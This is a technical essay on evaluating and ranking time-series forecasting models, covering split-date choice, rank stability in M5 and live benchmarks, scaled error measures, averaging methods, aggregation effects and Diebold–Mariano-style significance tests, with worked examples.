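Estimating a model's error and choosing the best model are different tasks. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2021) compared ten procedures for choosing among 50 models on 3,111 series, most of them daily series from the M4 competition. The procedures picked the model that did best on the later data only 7 to 10% of the time, against 2% for a random choice. But the chosen model was usually almost as accurate as the best one. Its RMSE was typically 0.28% higher with the best procedures and 0.58% higher with a single test period,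 the worst of the ten. On series with fewer than 1,000 observations, the difference ranged from about 1.2% to 2.25%, and a single test period was again the worst procedure.

Shuffled cross-validation was among the worst methods for estimating error in the 2020 study, yet here its typical loss was only 0.32%. One likely reason is that a bias shared by all the models doesn't affect their ranking.

The success rate is low partly because the study defined the best model as the winner on the last 30% of each series, which is only one test period. With 50 models, many of them variants of the same algorithm, luck must often have decided which came first, and no procedure could have predicted that.

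### Choosing the split date

Researchers who choose a split date usually have the whole series in front of them. Suppose two models are equally good, and each year's difference in score is an independent draw that is as likely to favour one as the other. A researcher who would like A to win can test on the last year, the last two years and so on up to five. The chance that A wins on at least one of these test periods is

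$$1 - \binom{10}{5}\Big/4^5 \approx 75\%,$$

rather than the 50% for a date fixed in advance. With ten possible dates it is 82%. The researcher need not intend to cheat. Someone who sees strange results for 2020 might decide in good faith that the test should start in 2021.

Peter Hansen and Allan Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, showed that significance tests can then produce far too many false positives. The risk is greatest with short test periods, while long ones give the test the most power to detect a real difference. Their remedy is to run the test at every admissible split date, take the smallest p-value, and compare it with the values it would take if there were no real difference, instead of with the usual 5%.

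In *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, Barbara Rossi and Atsushi Inoue (2012) address the related choice of how much data to use for fitting. They calculate the test statistic for a wide range of window sizes and use either the largest value or the average, each with its own critical values. This guards against picking a favourable window and can reveal a real difference that one unlucky window would have hidden.

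These tests are designed to compare two models, or a model with a benchmark. For a table of 20 models, the simplest safeguard is to publish the ranking for every reasonable split date. Fixing one date in advance prevents the researcher from choosing a favourable one, but that date can still give a misleading ranking by chance.

### Testing whether the better model changes over time

Two models can have the same average error over a test period although each was clearly better for half of it. Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi (2010), in *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments*, proposed a test that follows the difference through time. They call it the fluctuation test. Let $d_j$ be the loss difference in week $j$. The analyst averages it over a moving window of $m$ weeks and divides by the standard error:

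$$F_t = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt m}\sum_{j=t-m/2}^{t+m/2-1} d_j,$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ estimates the long-run variance of the loss differences, including the effect of correlation between nearby weeks. The test asks whether the largest absolute value of $F_t$ is too large for two models that were equally accurate throughout. If the window covers 30% of the test period, the critical value at the 5% level is about 3.0 rather than the usual 1.96, because the analyst is looking for the most extreme of many windows.

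Suppose the company tests two models for 100 weeks. A's penalty is on average 2 units lower than B's in the first 50 weeks and 2 units higher in the last 50, with independent weekly noise that has a standard deviation of 3. The overall average difference is about zero, so an ordinary test, such as the Diebold–Mariano test, would probably find nothing. A 30-week average within either half has a standard error of 0.55, which puts $F_t$ at around 3.7 in one direction and then the other. (In practice the company would have to estimate the noise, and the change of leader would inflate the estimate and make the test less sensitive.)

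A significant result doesn't necessarily mean that the leader changed, because $F_t$ would also have been large if A had been better by the same amount every week. The analyst should therefore plot $F_t$ over the whole period. Giacomini and Rossi also propose a separate test for a single reversal. The company can't use either test to predict which model will be better next year, but if the plot crosses zero several times, that is a good reason not to rely on the overall average.

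### Rank stability in the M5 competition

The M5 competition used 42,840 Walmart sales series, but all final scores came from the same 28 days. In *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021) studied whether the competition's ranking would have held on similar data. They define rank stability as the average correlation between the rankings an evaluation gives on equivalent datasets. The correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Swapping first and second place lowers it to 0.9 with five methods but barely affects it with 50, so the researchers calculated it for the top 5, 10, 20 and 50 entries.

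The series form 12 levels, from 30,490 series for single items in single stores up to one series for Walmart's total sales. The official measure, the weighted root mean squared scaled error, divides each series' squared error by the average squared daily change in its past sales and takes the square root. It then weights the series by their recent dollar sales, with the same total weight for each level, so the total sales series counts for one-twelfth of the score.

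The researchers imitated a second dataset by splitting the items into two random halves, rebuilding the higher levels in each, and ranking the entries on both. Across 76 such splits, the top five's rankings on the official measure had an average correlation of only 0.29, even though each half contained 15,245 items. The average correlation was 0.41 for the top 10, 0.24 for the top 20 and 0.56 for the top 50.

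Several other measures were more stable. Without the dollar weights, the official measure's correlation for the top five rose to 0.58, and that of the weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE, total absolute error divided by total sales) reached 0.83. Both measures still give each level equal weight. When the researchers instead pooled all the series and averaged the scale-free errors, every correlation was 0.96 or higher. In this average, total sales are one series among tens of thousands, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the lower levels, which may not suit a company that cares about its total sales.

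All these comparisons used the same 28 days, so even a correlation of 1 wouldn't show that a ranking holds at other times. The researchers therefore also compared the first 14 days with the last 14. The table gives the correlations for the top 50 entries.

| Measure | Random halves, all levels | Random halves, single items | First and last 14 days, all levels | First and last 14 days, single items |
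|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official measure | 0.56 | 0.93 | −0.14 | 0.74 |
| Same, without dollar weights | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| WAPE | 0.88 | 0.96 | −0.07 | 0.40 |
| MAE | 0.64 | 0.98 | −0.18 | 0.56 |

For each measure, the rankings agreed less between the two fortnights than between random halves of the items. With all levels included, a method's rank in the first fortnight was almost useless for predicting its rank in the second.

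I think Hewamalage and colleagues go too far in reading the correlation of −0.14 as a sign that methods that did better in the first fortnight did worse in the second. Even if the 50 methods were independent, the correlation would have a standard error of about 0.14, so the result is compatible with zero. Selecting the 50 methods with the best scores over the full 28 days also lowers the correlation, because a method with a poor first fortnight could be among them only if its second was good.

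The researchers caution that some methods may be better at short range. All the forecasts came from one origin, so the first half tested forecasts 1 to 14 days ahead and the second half 15 to 28 days ahead. The researchers consider this less important because rankings at the level of single items were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.74. That stability only partly supports their conclusion, because a forecast of total sales depends heavily on getting the overall level of sales right, which may be harder further ahead, while errors for single items come largely from day-to-day noise. Testing each fortnight with forecasts made just before it would separate the effect of the horizon from that of the test period.

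Another experiment suggests why rankings at the higher levels are so unstable. The researchers multiplied each method's forecasts by the constant that, in hindsight, minimised its error, then ranked the methods again. With the official measure, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the original for single items but only 0.62 for total sales. The ranking on total sales depended heavily on whether a method happened to forecast the right overall level for those four weeks. Some entrants, including those in second and fifth place, had used such multipliers in the competition.

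The researchers tested a compromise between the levels by using only single items and total sales and varying the weight on total sales. For the top 50 methods, a weight of about 5% preserved most of the stability, although it still made total sales count about 1,500 times as much as an average item. They suggest that longer test periods might also stabilise the ranking, but didn't test this. They expect broad conclusions from M5 to hold, such as the effectiveness of methods based on decision trees, but not the exact order of the entries.

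### LiveHouse-TS and longer live records

A live benchmark collects forecasts before the outcomes exist, so nobody can choose the test period after seeing the results, and the outcomes can't have been in the training data. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a live benchmark that tests time series foundation models on public data such as river flow, air quality, Bitcoin prices and earthquake counts. It scores each model only on outcomes released after that model joined. The benchmark uses seventeen datasets, but only ten were complete enough for the published results, which cover eight foundation models and four classical methods.

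Its weekly ranking uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends absolute error to forecasts that give a whole distribution. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$, and $y$ is the actual outcome, then

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z) - \mathbb{1}(z \ge y)\big)^2\,dz.$$

For a point forecast, $F$ jumps from 0 to 1 at the forecast. The squared difference is then 1 between the forecast and the outcome and 0 elsewhere, so the integral equals the absolute error. The power company's forecaster, using her earlier distribution for tomorrow's demand, would score 5.4 if demand was 500 MWh and 157.4 if the heatwave raised it to 700. A point forecast of 500 would score 0 and 200 in those two cases.

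Over weeks 27 to 30 of 2026, roughly July, first place moved among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS, and several mid-ranked models also swapped places. This is good evidence that no model always ranks first, but weaker evidence that the models' true accuracy changed from week to week. With only ten datasets and one week of data at a time, closely matched models would swap places by chance.

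The results for June are more surprising. Wen and colleagues ranked the 12 methods on each dataset and averaged the ranks, so a lower average is better.

| Model | Average rank by RMSE | Average rank by CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | **3.30** | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| TiRex | 4.00 | 7.05 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4.70 | **2.30** |
| ARIMA (classical) | 7.45 | 8.70 |
| Toto-1.0 | 10.70 | 2.95 |

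On three static benchmarks, Chronos-2 ranked first by CRPS, followed by TiRex and TimesFM-2.5. In June, these three ranked lowest among the foundation models by CRPS, while Moirai-2.0 and Toto-1.0 led. Wen and colleagues conclude that static benchmarks don't measure how well models perform when the data change. They note that Moirai-2.0 also had the most stable scores over time.

Their July rankings make this explanation doubtful. The three leaders of the static benchmarks were among the four models that took turns in first place, and Moirai-2.0 wasn't. If a lasting ability to handle change had put Moirai-2.0 ahead in June, it should have helped in July too. June may have been an unusual month. Converting each model's output into a common set of quantiles, as the benchmark does, may also have affected the rankings, since the three models did well by RMSE in the same month. Wen and colleagues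 also say that foundation models consistently beat the classical methods. Most did, but ARIMA had a better average rank than TimesFM-2.5 by CRPS and than Toto-1.0 by RMSE.

Two months is a short record, and the other live benchmarks that Wen and colleagues list, Impermanent and TS-Arena, also date from 2026. Epidemic forecasting has a longer record. From 2020, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of deaths in the United States from many research teams. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality…*, Estee Cramer and colleagues (2022) evaluated 27 of the individual models. The models' accuracy varied greatly over time and between places, but the hub's ensemble, which combined the teams' forecasts, was the most consistently accurate. An ensemble has an advantage when conditions keep changing, because its models rarely all fail in the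 same way at once. A company that can't tell which of several good models will be most accurate next year can therefore average their forecasts instead of relying on last year's most accurate model.

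## Averaging errors over many series and datasets

A power company that ranks its models on many series has to combine their errors into one number. Suppose it serves a city that uses about 10,000 MWh a day and nine villages that use about 20 MWh each. Model A misses by 300 MWh in the city and by 2 MWh in each village. Model B misses by 310 MWh in the city and by 1 MWh in each village. The average of the ten MAEs is 31.8 MWh for A and 31.9 MWh for B, so A ranks first, although B's error is half as large in every village. The city contributes 94% of A's total absolute error and more than 99.9% of its total squared error.

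A's win is the right result if a megawatt-hour of error costs the same everywhere. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* accepts that some businesses care most about their largest series, but warns that unscaled scores change with the units. If the company recorded the city's demand in gigawatt-hours and the villages' in megawatt-hours, the averages would be 1.83 for A and 0.93 for B, and B would win. Mixed units are unavoidable in a benchmark that covers electricity, rainfall and exchange rates, so an unscaled average weights its datasets arbitrarily.

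### MASE and RMSSE

In 2006 Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed dividing each series' error by the average error of a naive forecast on the same series' training data. The naive forecast repeats the value from $m$ periods earlier, such as yesterday's demand ($m = 1$) or demand on the same day last week ($m = 7$). If the training data run from period 1 to $T$ and the model forecasts the next $h$ periods, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) and the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) are

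$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h}|e_{T+i}|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}, \qquad \text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h}e_{T+i}^2}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}(y_t-y_{t-m})^2}}.$$

Suppose demand changes by an average of 500 MWh from one day to the next in the city and 2 MWh in each village. A's MASE is 0.6 in the city and 1 in each village, while B's is 0.62 in the city and 0.5 in each village. A's average is 0.96 and B's is 0.51, so B ranks first.

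The divisor comes from past data, so it doesn't affect which forecast is best for a given series. The median still minimises expected MASE, and the mean still minimises expected RMSSE. *On Forecast Stability* (2023) notes that MASE therefore favours all-zero forecasts when demand is intermittent.

A MASE below 1 means that the model's average error was smaller than the naive forecast's in the training data. A MASE above 1 is harder to interpret, because the naive forecast in the formula is often easier to make. With $m = 1$ it is for only one period ahead, while the model may have to forecast 18 months ahead. In a random walk with normally distributed steps, the best forecast is the last value, but its expected error $k$ months ahead is $\sqrt{k}$ times its error one month ahead. Over an 18-month horizon, this forecast has a MASE of about 2.9. MASEs for different horizons are therefore not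 comparable unless the naive forecasts in each divisor are made as far ahead as the model's.

All the methods in a comparison also need the same divisor. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, report that their first results made their company's rule for choosing forecasts look much worse than its standard method. They had mistakenly divided the rule's RMSE by the naive forecast's MAE instead of its RMSE. Since MAE is never larger than RMSE, this inflated the rule's score but not the others. With the correct divisor, the rule's error was 23.5% lower than the standard method's.

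### When the naive error is close to zero

A scaled error can become enormous if the series hardly moved in the past. Suppose a pumping station has used about 10 MWh a day for years, with an average daily change of 0.02 MWh. Then the operator installs another pump and demand rises to 12 MWh. A model that still forecasts 10 MWh is off by 2 MWh, which gives a MASE of 100. If the company's other 99 series have an average MASE of 0.8, this one raises the overall average to about 1.8. Happening to forecast 11 MWh for this series would lower a rival model's overall average by 0.5, more than halving its errors on all the others would.

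Scaling each series' errors by its past variation keeps the largest series from dominating the average, but series that varied little in the past can then dominate it. If a series' past values are all equal, the divisor is zero and the score is undefined. The evaluator can set a minimum for the divisor, but a sensible minimum depends on the series' units, and scaling was meant to remove that dependence.

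Many benchmarks divide a model's error by the naive forecast's error on the same test data, so that both have the same task. But in a short test, the naive forecast can be unusually good or bad. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents TimesX, a benchmark of 190 variables that include weekly Google searches, commodity prices and exchange rates. Its scores are ratios of a model's error to that of a seasonal naive forecast. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 had a ratio of 0.004 for searches about Black Friday deals and 9.4 for searches about climate change. The arithmetic mean of these ratios is 4.7, so GPT-5's error appears nearly five times as large as the naive forecast's. The geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, is 0.19, so GPT-5's error appears about one-fifth as large.

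### Arithmetic and geometric means

An arithmetic mean of error ratios can favour whichever model is used as the baseline. Suppose model A has an error of 10 on each of two datasets, and model B has errors of 5 and 20. If A is the baseline, B's ratios are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so A ranks first. If B is the baseline, A's ratios are 2 and 0.5, which also average 1.25, so B ranks first. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, so the models tie.

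In general, let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the two models' errors on dataset $i$, $r_i$ the baseline's error and $D$ the number of datasets. Then

$$\frac{\left(\prod_i a_i/r_i\right)^{1/D}}{\left(\prod_i b_i/r_i\right)^{1/D}} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{D}\frac{a_i}{b_i}\right)^{1/D}.$$

If each model's errors are divided by a baseline's and the ratios are averaged with a geometric mean, the baseline cancels when models are compared, so it can't affect their order. Two benchmarks for time series foundation models, *fev-bench* (2025) and *It's TIME* (2026), use geometric means partly because halving the error on one task exactly offsets doubling it on another. Geometric means are also less sensitive to very large ratios than arithmetic means.

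Geometric means are more sensitive than arithmetic means to very small error ratios. A model with twice the baseline's error on nine datasets and a thousandth of it on the tenth has a geometric mean of 0.94, so it appears to beat the baseline. To limit this effect, *fev-bench* replaces any ratio below 0.01 with 0.01 and any above 100 with 100. This raises the geometric mean in the example to 1.18, so the baseline wins. However, if any ratio falls outside the limits, replacing it can make the ranking depend on the choice of baseline.

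### Averaging ranks

Another way to avoid the problem of units is to rank the models on each dataset and average the ranks. An extreme error on one dataset can then only drop a model to last place on that dataset. But ranks don't reflect the size of the differences, so a model that is slightly better on nine datasets and far worse on the tenth can still come first.

A model's average rank also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose A beats B on three datasets and B beats A on two, so their average ranks are 1.4 and 1.6. A third model, C, is then added, and it comes last on the three datasets where A wins and between B and A on the other two. A's average rank becomes 1.8 and B's stays at 1.6, so B overtakes A although neither model's forecasts have changed. The average win rate, which is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, has the same problem.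 If there are no ties, it puts the models in the same order as the average rank.

*What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) identifies this problem in public leaderboards, where new entries keep arriving. When models are ordered by average rank, a new entry can reverse the order of two older ones that nobody has rerun. The geometric mean of scaled errors avoids this because it uses only a model's own scores and those of a fixed baseline.

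### Five networks and 14 datasets

Papers on new forecasting networks often report that the new network beats the others in nearly every comparison. PatchTST's paper reported the lowest MSE for its network in 87.5% of comparisons, and TimeXer's in 85.7%. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested these two against three other leading networks on 14 datasets. They gave each network the same tuning budget of 40 trials, trained the tuned version with three random seeds, and averaged the MSE over four forecast horizons. The table omits the fifth network, TimeMixer, but the ranks, which are averaged over the datasets, include it.

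| Network | Average MSE | MSE on MotorImagery | Average MSE without MotorImagery | Average rank by MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | **0.57** | **1.69** | **0.48** | **2.93** |
| TimeXer | 0.71 | 3.65 | 0.49 | **2.93** |
| PatchTST | 0.74 | 3.77 | 0.50 | **2.93** |
| DLinear | 0.80 | 4.59 | 0.51 | 3.21 |

iTransformer appears to win easily, but nearly all of its lead comes from MotorImagery, a dataset of brain recordings. It beat TimeXer by 1.96 there, which adds 0.14 to the gap between their averages over 14 datasets, and the whole gap is 0.14. Without that dataset, the four networks are between 0.48 and 0.51. Their average ranks are also nearly equal, so in this case ranks give a better picture of typical performance than the average MSE does. Someone who works with brain recordings, however, should pay attention to the difference that the ranks conceal.

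TimeMixer is a more extreme case. It sometimes failed to converge on a dataset of exchange rates, where its MSE averaged about 33,700 across seeds, but its best runs scored 1.4. This dataset raised its overall average MSE to 2,408, but its average rank was 3.00, in the middle of the five.

The choice of forecast horizons can also change which model ranks first. Brigato and colleagues left out one horizon at a time on six of the datasets and got these average MSEs.

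| Horizon left out (time steps) | TimeXer | iTransformer | PatchTST | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | **0.435** | 0.437 | 0.438 | 0.486 |
| 192 | **0.417** | 0.418 | 0.420 | 0.462 |
| 336 | 0.360 | 0.371 | 0.357 | **0.335** |
| 720 | 0.323 | **0.318** | 0.322 | 0.406 |

The four cases produce three different winners. TimeXer wins two of them, by 0.002 and 0.001, and a change of random seeds could easily reverse either result. DLinear jumps from last to first because its error relative to the other models changes sharply with the horizon. The averages imply that its MSE was about 0.68 at a horizon of 336, against 0.43 to 0.47 for the others, but only 0.47 at 720, against 0.57 to 0.59. It would therefore rank last in a test at 336 steps alone, the only horizon one published benchmark uses, and first in a test at 720 alone.

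Grouping similar datasets can also change how often a model wins. The iTransformer paper averaged its results on four closely related datasets about electricity transformers, which raised the model's share of wins from 33.3% to 71.4%. Averaging keeps four near-copies of one dataset from counting four times, but there is also a good argument for leaving them separate. Readers can't tell how much the choice mattered unless the paper reports both results.

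Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) extended the study to eight models and 14 datasets in the journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*. They trained about 5,000 networks and again found that slight changes to the set-up or the metric cast doubt on claims that new models are advancing the state of the art.

### The market total and the individual customer

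An evaluator can add up many series and score forecasts of the total, instead of averaging the errors on each series. Islam and Mohammed found that this can reverse a ranking. They work for Field Nation, an American marketplace where businesses hire technicians for on-site jobs. They tested 24 forecasting methods and a plain seasonal naive forecast on 67 months of sales, forecasting six months ahead from successive cut-off dates. Their baseline was the company's standard method, which takes sales in the same month of the previous year and adjusts them for recent growth.

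| | Market total | 1,887 individual customers |
|---|---|---|
| Methods compared | 19 | 25 |
| Cut-off dates | 22 | 8 |
| Baseline's place | 2nd | 23rd |
| Baseline's place with the same 19 methods and 8 dates | 2nd | 17th |

The two columns also use different error measures, WAPE for the total and RMSSE for the customers, but this doesn't explain the reversal, because scoring the total by RMSSE moved the baseline up to first. The second column counts small customers as much as large ones, but that doesn't matter much either. Weighting the customers by their sales raised the baseline only from 23rd to 20th.

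The main reason is that customers' ups and downs partly cancel in the total. In a typical month, the total moves by 7% of its average level, while the figure for the median customer is 32%. If 1,887 customers of equal size varied independently by 32%, their total would move by only 0.7%. The rest of the total's movement probably comes from seasonal changes that many customers share and from a few very large accounts.

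A simple model shows why this helps the baseline. Suppose a customer's monthly sales are a constant plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. A forecast that repeats last year's figure has an expected squared error of $2\sigma^2$, because it adds last year's noise to this year's. The average of the last 12 months has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2(1 + 1/12)$, so repeating last year's figure gives an RMSE 36% higher. When sales are summed across customers, most of the noise cancels and what remains is the shared seasonal pattern, which last year's figure captures and a 12-month average misses. In the study, a moving average that gives more weight to recent months ranked seventh on individual customers, with a mean RMSSE of 0.850 against the baseline's 1.090.

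To see where the change happens, Islam and Mohammed divided all 5,779 customers into groups and scored forecasts of each group's total. The table shows the baseline's WAPE rank among 19 methods.

| Number of groups | Customers per group | Baseline's place, grouped by size | Baseline's place, grouped at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,779 | 2nd | 2nd |
| 5 | 1,156 | 14th | 6th |
| 25 | 231 | 14th | 10th |
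| 125 | 46 | 16th | 15th |
| 625 | 9 | 16th | 16th |

When they grouped customers by size, most of the fall had happened by the time there were five groups, each with more than a thousand customers. With random groups the fall was more gradual, since every group received some of the large accounts and its total was smoother. The baseline's exact rank on the market total is less certain, because it is based on about two dozen overlapping forecasts of a single series. By RMSSE, the baseline ranked first in the main comparison and fifth on the market total.

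They then repeated the test on M5's Walmart data, summed by month, with seven simple methods. A similar baseline came first on total sales and last on the 30,490 series for single items in single stores. When they added five foundation models, the baseline came second of 12 on the total and last on the single series. A foundation model called FlowState was best on the total, while a form of exponential smoothing was best on the single series.

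Aggregation doesn't always favour simple methods, though. In the M5 competition itself, the top entries beat the simple benchmarks by the most at the highest levels of aggregation and by only a few per cent on single items. Islam and Mohammed attribute the difference to the methods compared, since M5's leaders had trained large models across the whole hierarchy. So the level of aggregation can change a ranking, but the direction of the change depends on the methods being ranked.

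If noise in the individual series causes the reversal, the reversal should be weaker where those series are already smooth. Islam and Mohammed checked this on 304 monthly series of visitor nights in Australian regions. The baseline again fell from first of seven methods on the national total to last on the individual series, but only one of the other six was significantly better than it there, compared with all six on M5's individual series. The smaller number of series doesn't seem to explain the difference, because when they cut M5 down to 304 series, between three and six of the methods were still significantly better.

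Both of the firm's rankings are valid because they serve different purposes. A power company that buys electricity for a whole town should rank its models on the town's total, even though a single series gives a less certain ranking. If it also forecasts each household's bill, it needs a second ranking, and the best model may differ. A ranking pooled over households can also hide differences between groups of them. When Field Nation's customers were divided into four groups by how regular their spending was, the method that ranked first overall was best in only two.

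### Stability within one design

The ranking of methods on individual customers was very stable. Islam and Mohammed redrew the customers with replacement 2,000 times, and the baseline came 23rd in 1,992 redraws and within one place of that in the other eight. But every redraw used the same dates and scored the customers separately, so no number of redraws could have shown that the baseline comes second on the total.

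Let $\Delta_d$ be the difference between two methods' expected scores under a design $d$, which is a choice of level, horizon, weights and error measure. Resampling the series shows how precisely the data determine $\Delta_d$. Adding more series makes the estimate more precise, but it does not show how the methods compare under another design, where the difference may have the opposite sign. The baseline's low rank on individual customers and its high rank on the total are estimates of different quantities.

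*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (October 2026) reports the same contrast. Model rankings were nearly identical across its regenerated versions of GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark for time series foundation models, with average correlations of at least 0.987, but one model's rank depended heavily on the horizon. Across eight kinds of pattern, Toto 2.0 had an average rank by scaled error of 2.1 on short horizons and 5.4 on long ones.

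Small benchmarks often can't rank models precisely, even under one design. Liu, Zhou and colleagues drew 20 random subsets of each size from TimesX's 190 variables and compared the models on each. With 10 to 40 variables, about as many as most similar benchmarks have, the ranges of the models' scores overlapped heavily, so the order depended on which variables were drawn. With more variables, the ranges narrowed and the order became more stable. Part of both effects was inevitable because larger subsets drawn without replacement share most of their variables.

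Foundation-model leaderboards may need far more datasets to separate closely ranked models. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* estimates that two entries on GIFT-Eval, which has 28 datasets, can be distinguished only if their average ranks differ by about 6.8 places. Detecting the median gap would take about 48 times as many datasets. Since uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of datasets, this implies a median gap of about one place.

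Model rankings can change between periods even on a benchmark with many variables. On 120 search variables in TimesX, Google's language model Gemini-2.0-Flash had a lower scaled error than the foundation model TimesFM-2.5 before June 2024 (0.514 against 0.563) but a higher one afterwards (0.594 against 0.573). Liu and colleagues split the test at June 2024 because Gemini's training data end there, and they interpret its worse results afterwards as a sign of leakage.

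## Significance tests for comparing many models

Two equally good models almost never get the same score. A significance test estimates how likely a gap at least as large as the observed one would be if the models were equally good. This probability is the p-value, and by convention analysts call a gap significant if its p-value is below 5%.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test for two sets of forecasts in 1995. It has four steps.

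1. For each of the $T$ test periods, subtract the second forecast's penalty from the first's to get the loss difference $d_t$.
2. Average the differences to get $\bar d$.
3. Estimate their long-run variance, which includes the covariance between nearby periods. For forecasts made $h$ periods ahead,

$$\hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j, \qquad \hat\gamma_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=j+1}^{T}(d_t-\bar d)(d_{t-j}-\bar d).$$

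4. Compute $\text{DM} = \sqrt T\,\bar d/\hat\omega$. If it is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

The sum stops at $h-1$ because of how the forecasts overlap. On Saturday the power company forecasts Monday's demand, and on Sunday it forecasts Tuesday's. Neither forecast can allow for what happens on Monday, so their errors are likely to be related. The forecast for Wednesday is made on Monday, when the events that Monday's forecast could not allow for are already known. If the forecasts make the best use of the available information, the error of a two-day-ahead forecast is correlated only with the errors for the neighbouring days.

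In small samples, the test finds too many significant differences. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed a correction that shrinks the statistic to

$$\sqrt{T+1-2h+\frac{h(h-1)}{T}}\;\frac{\bar d}{\hat\omega}$$

and compares it with a Student t distribution with $T-1$ degrees of freedom.

Suppose the company compares two forecasts, each made two days ahead, over 12 days. The differences in absolute error are 11, 13, 9, −1, −5, −3, 9, 13, 11, 3, −3 and 3 MWh, which average 5 MWh in favour of the second forecast. Their variance $\hat\gamma_0$ is 42 and the covariance between neighbouring days $\hat\gamma_1$ is 22, so the long-run variance is 42 + 2 × 22 = 86.

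| Calculation | Standard error (MWh) | Test statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary t-test, days treated as independent | 1.95 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Diebold–Mariano | 2.68 | 1.87 | 0.06 |
| Diebold–Mariano with the small-sample correction | 3.06 | 1.63 | 0.13 |

The second forecast's good days come in runs, so 12 days provide less evidence than 12 independent cases would. An analyst who ignored this would report a significant improvement.

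Twelve days are also too few to estimate covariances well. The estimated long-run variance can be negative, which leaves the statistic undefined. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) reports that, in simulations of forecasts six periods ahead, this happened about 20% of the time with 16 periods and more than 40% with eight. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, but then any difference counts as significant. For forecasts more than one period ahead, the 2017 paper recommends a different variance estimator, which Laura Coroneo and Fabrizio Iacone proposed in 2016.

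### What the test assumes

The forecast errors need not be normal or independent, and the two forecasts' errors may be correlated. But the loss difference must have the same expected value throughout the test period, and its correlation between periods must fade quickly as the periods get further apart.

Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, showed that when relative accuracy changes over time, the usual variance estimate becomes too large because the change is treated as persistent noise. In long samples, the test then almost never gives a false positive, but it can miss real differences in average accuracy. They propose measuring each day's deviation from a local average instead of the average for the whole period.

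In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2015), Diebold wrote that he and Mariano intended their test for comparing forecasts, not models. The test takes the forecasts as given, however they were produced. Much of the later literature instead uses it to choose between models, by fitting them to part of a historical dataset and forecasting the rest. Diebold objects that this wastes data, and that simpler and more convincing comparisons are possible with the full sample.

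Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, agree that the test is not very powerful for testing whether a model's additional parameters are zero. But they defend held-out comparisons as a safeguard against searching through many models. They simulated 50 outcomes of pure noise and tried every regression with four predictors from a pool of candidates. As a benchmark, they used the margin by which a single regression chosen in advance would beat the true model, which has no predictors, 5% of the time on its own fitting data. With 25 candidates, the best regression reached this margin more than 70% of the time on the fitting data. On new data, it took 20 candidates, and therefore 4,845 regressions, for the best one to reach it even 5% of the time.

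### When one model contains the other

A model that uses temperature alone is nested in one that uses temperature and humidity, because setting the humidity coefficient to zero turns the larger model into the smaller one. If humidity is irrelevant, the larger model still estimates a coefficient for it, and the estimate adds noise to its forecasts. Clark and West (2005), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, point out that the smaller model should then have the lower MSE. Equal MSEs are therefore evidence in favour of the larger model.

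The size of the penalty follows from a little algebra. Let $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ be the forecasts of the smaller and larger models, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ their errors. Since $e_2 = e_1 + (\hat y_1 - \hat y_2)$,

$$e_2^2 = e_1^2 + 2e_1(\hat y_1-\hat y_2) + (\hat y_1-\hat y_2)^2.$$

If the smaller model is correct, its errors are unpredictable and the middle term averages zero. The larger model's MSE is then higher by the average squared gap between the forecasts, so Clark and West subtract that amount from it before testing the difference. If the smaller model's MSE is 400, the larger model's is 410 and the average squared gap is 30, the larger model's adjusted MSE is 380. The test can therefore favour a model whose actual forecasts were worse. Hansen and Timmermann note that this adjustment weakens the safeguard against searching, which depends on larger models being at a disadvantage.

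The usual normal approximation for the Diebold–Mariano statistic also fails when models are nested and the additional predictors are useless. The two models' forecasts become identical as the training data grow, so the average loss difference and its standard error both shrink to zero. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, avoid this failure by adding a small random disturbance to the statistic's numerator and denominator.

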